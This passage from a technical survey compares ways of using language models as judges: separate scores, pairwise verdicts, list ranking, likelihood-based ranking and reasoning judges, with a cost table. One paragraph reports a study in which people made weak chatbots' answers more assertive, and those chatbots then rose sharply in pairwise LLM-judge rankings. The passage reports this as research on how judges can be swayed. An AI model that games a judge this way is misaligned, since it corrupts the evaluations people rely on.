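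Scores may be stable partly because they are coarse. When two answers followed the rules equally well, so that a tie was correct, separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time. Pairwise verdicts were ties only 2 to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. Tripathi and colleagues computed mean scores, which are almost never exactly equal, so they presumably rounded them. Rounding hides small shifts, and preferences based on unrounded means might flip more often.

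The judges were open-weight Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and newer judges may be harder to distract. The result matters most where someone gains from a high rank. When Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons and much less in one based on scores.

### Ranking by the likelihood of the text

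Logits can also rank candidates without any request for a verdict. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave a model the background to a research paper, its research question and one candidate hypothesis. They then measured how predictable the model found the hypothesis:

score = −(1/m) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | background, question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the hypothesis, and a lower score is better. A hypothesis whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 would score 0.84.

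The likelihood method uses the probability of every token in a candidate's text, while first-token ranking uses only the probabilities of the candidates' labels at one position. The likelihood method runs the model once per candidate and does not prompt it to judge which candidate is better.

Each of the 1,323 papers came with its real hypothesis and 15 alternatives, so guessing would put the real one first 6% of the time. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters put it first 33.1% of the time on average. GPT-5, which received all 16 hypotheses in one prompt, put it first 16.6% of the time.

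A second version used each token's raw logit instead of its log probability. It averaged 32.8%, but individual models ranged from 13.5% to 53.1%. The 53.1% came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, and was the highest of 14 combinations of model and score. Raw logits are also less dependable, because adding the same number to every logit at a position changes this score but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

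The study doesn't show that likelihood beats prompting in general, because the two weren't compared on the same model. GPT-5's logits weren't available through its interface, and none of the open-weight models received the ranking prompt. The study also used only one ranking prompt, which instructed GPT-5 to rank all 16 hypotheses but return only the top five.

That prompt distorts one of the results. Rajwal and colleagues report that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above an alternative in 37.4% of pairs, and call this worse than a random order. They counted the real hypothesis as last whenever GPT-5 left it out, and a random list of five would score only 27% under this rule. If the 11 omitted hypotheses were counted as tied with each other instead, GPT-5 would score about 57%, against 50% for guessing. The open-weight models' likelihoods scored 69 to 74%, so they would still lead, but by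 less.

Other prompted judges have done much better on this material. In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) created the hypotheses and had models compare the real one with each alternative, in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 81.0%, close to the best raw-logit result of 82.2%. GPT-4o was right only 59.6% of the time, largely because its choice changed when the order was reversed in 61.5% of pairs. This test takes 30 calls per paper because the real hypothesis is known in advance, so only pairs that include it need comparing. Ranking 16 candidates without that knowledge, by comparing every pair in both orders, would take 240 calls, while the likelihood method needs 16 passes.

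The way Liu, Yang and colleagues built the data could also favour likelihood scores. A language model extracted the real hypothesis from the finished paper, whereas the alternatives came from combining ideas into new hypotheses. Ten of them used only some of the ideas behind the real one, and five used ideas from other papers. The real hypothesis may therefore differ in both wording and substance, and a likelihood score depends on both. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, since the papers date from 2024 or later and the training data of the best models ended in 2023.

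Scoring chatbot answers by likelihood favors text that the model expects, so a common misconception in familiar words could beat a correct but unusual explanation. Wang, Brahman and colleagues instead had a small model guess the instruction from each answer, then scored the answer by how many words the guess shared with the real instruction. This method picked the right answer 34.5% of the time on RewardBench 2, compared with 21.0% for lists. It helped most with off-topic answers, which lead the model to guess the wrong instruction.

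### Judges that reason first

Reasoning seems to help both scoring and pairwise comparison. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges of both kinds and found that the ones that reasoned were more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with a stronger judge model, which supplied the labels. The study also used the judges to train other models. With pairwise judges, each answer's reward was its average win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. This took far more computation than scoring each answer separately, especially with reasoning.

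But reasoning also narrows the judgment distributions of newer models, as explanations did with GPT-4o and Llama. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate videos from 1 to 5. All three reasoning models put nearly all their probability on one score with thinking on, and spread it more widely with thinking off or at its lowest setting. Narrow distributions make mean scores and first-token probabilities less informative, but they don't affect direct ranking, which uses only the written list.

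None of these tests compares all three methods with the same reasoning judge.

### Cost and access for ten candidates

The next table assumes that the question and instructions take 300 tokens and each answer 400. The judge gives no explanation.

| | Separate scores | Direct ranking | First-token ranking | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for one run | 10 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Calls for five runs | 50 | 5 | 5 | 450 |
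| Input tokens for one run | 7,000 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 99,000 |
| Output for one run | 10 scores | 10 identifiers | 1 token | 90 verdicts |
| Logprobs | Only for mean scores | Not needed | Needed for all ten identifiers | Only for averaged probabilities |
| Ties | Common with whole numbers, rare with means | None, unless the prompt allows them | Almost none | If the prompt allows them or the two orders conflict |
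| Adding an eleventh candidate | 1 call, old scores stay valid | New run | New run | 20 calls, old verdicts stay valid |

For instructions of length q and n candidate answers of length a, the input is n(q + a) tokens for separate scores, q + na for the two list methods and n(n − 1)(q + 2a) for all pairs. Doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the input for separate scores and the list methods, and roughly quadruples it for all pairs.

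First-token ranking needs logprobs, and even a provider that returns them may return too few. Gulati and Wunder describe a limit of 20 per position, which ten letters could use up if each appeared both with and without a leading space.

Making fewer calls lowers the cost, but not in proportion. *SEAL* (2026) ranked eight candidate programs for each of a set of coding tasks and estimated the cost at prices typical of GPT-5. Ranking all eight programs in one list cost $6.74 in total, and scoring each program separately cost $17.10. These were 4% and 10% of the cost of comparing all pairs. Listing took an eighth as many calls as scoring but cost about two fifths as much, because each call still had to include all eight programs.

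Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. In the same test, they made up a tenth of the tokens for separate scores but about half of the cost. Reasoning therefore affects the cost more than answer length does. If the judge in the table wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the output would grow to about 10,000 tokens for separate scores and 90,000 for pairs. First-token ranking would also need the reasoning tokens, so it would save almost nothing over a short written list.

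Pairwise judging can still be worth its higher cost. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), it cost $55 to $105, compared with $2 to $7 for separate scoring, but it was the only method for which spending more generally made the results more accurate.

A program can also combine scores with pairwise verdicts. Fathullah and Gales use the mean and variance of each candidate's judgment distribution as a first estimate of its strength, then update that estimate with pairwise verdicts. A score counts for more when its distribution is narrow. This improved the rankings over pairwise comparison alone and adds only one call per candidate.

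When a judge ranks a list of answers, the order of two answers can depend on which others are present, which doesn't happen when it scores each answer separately. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the other two kept their order. With the replaced answer at the end of the prompt, the order of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the replaced answer at the start, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. Separate scores can be stored, but a developer who changes the judge model or the prompt has to score the old answers again.
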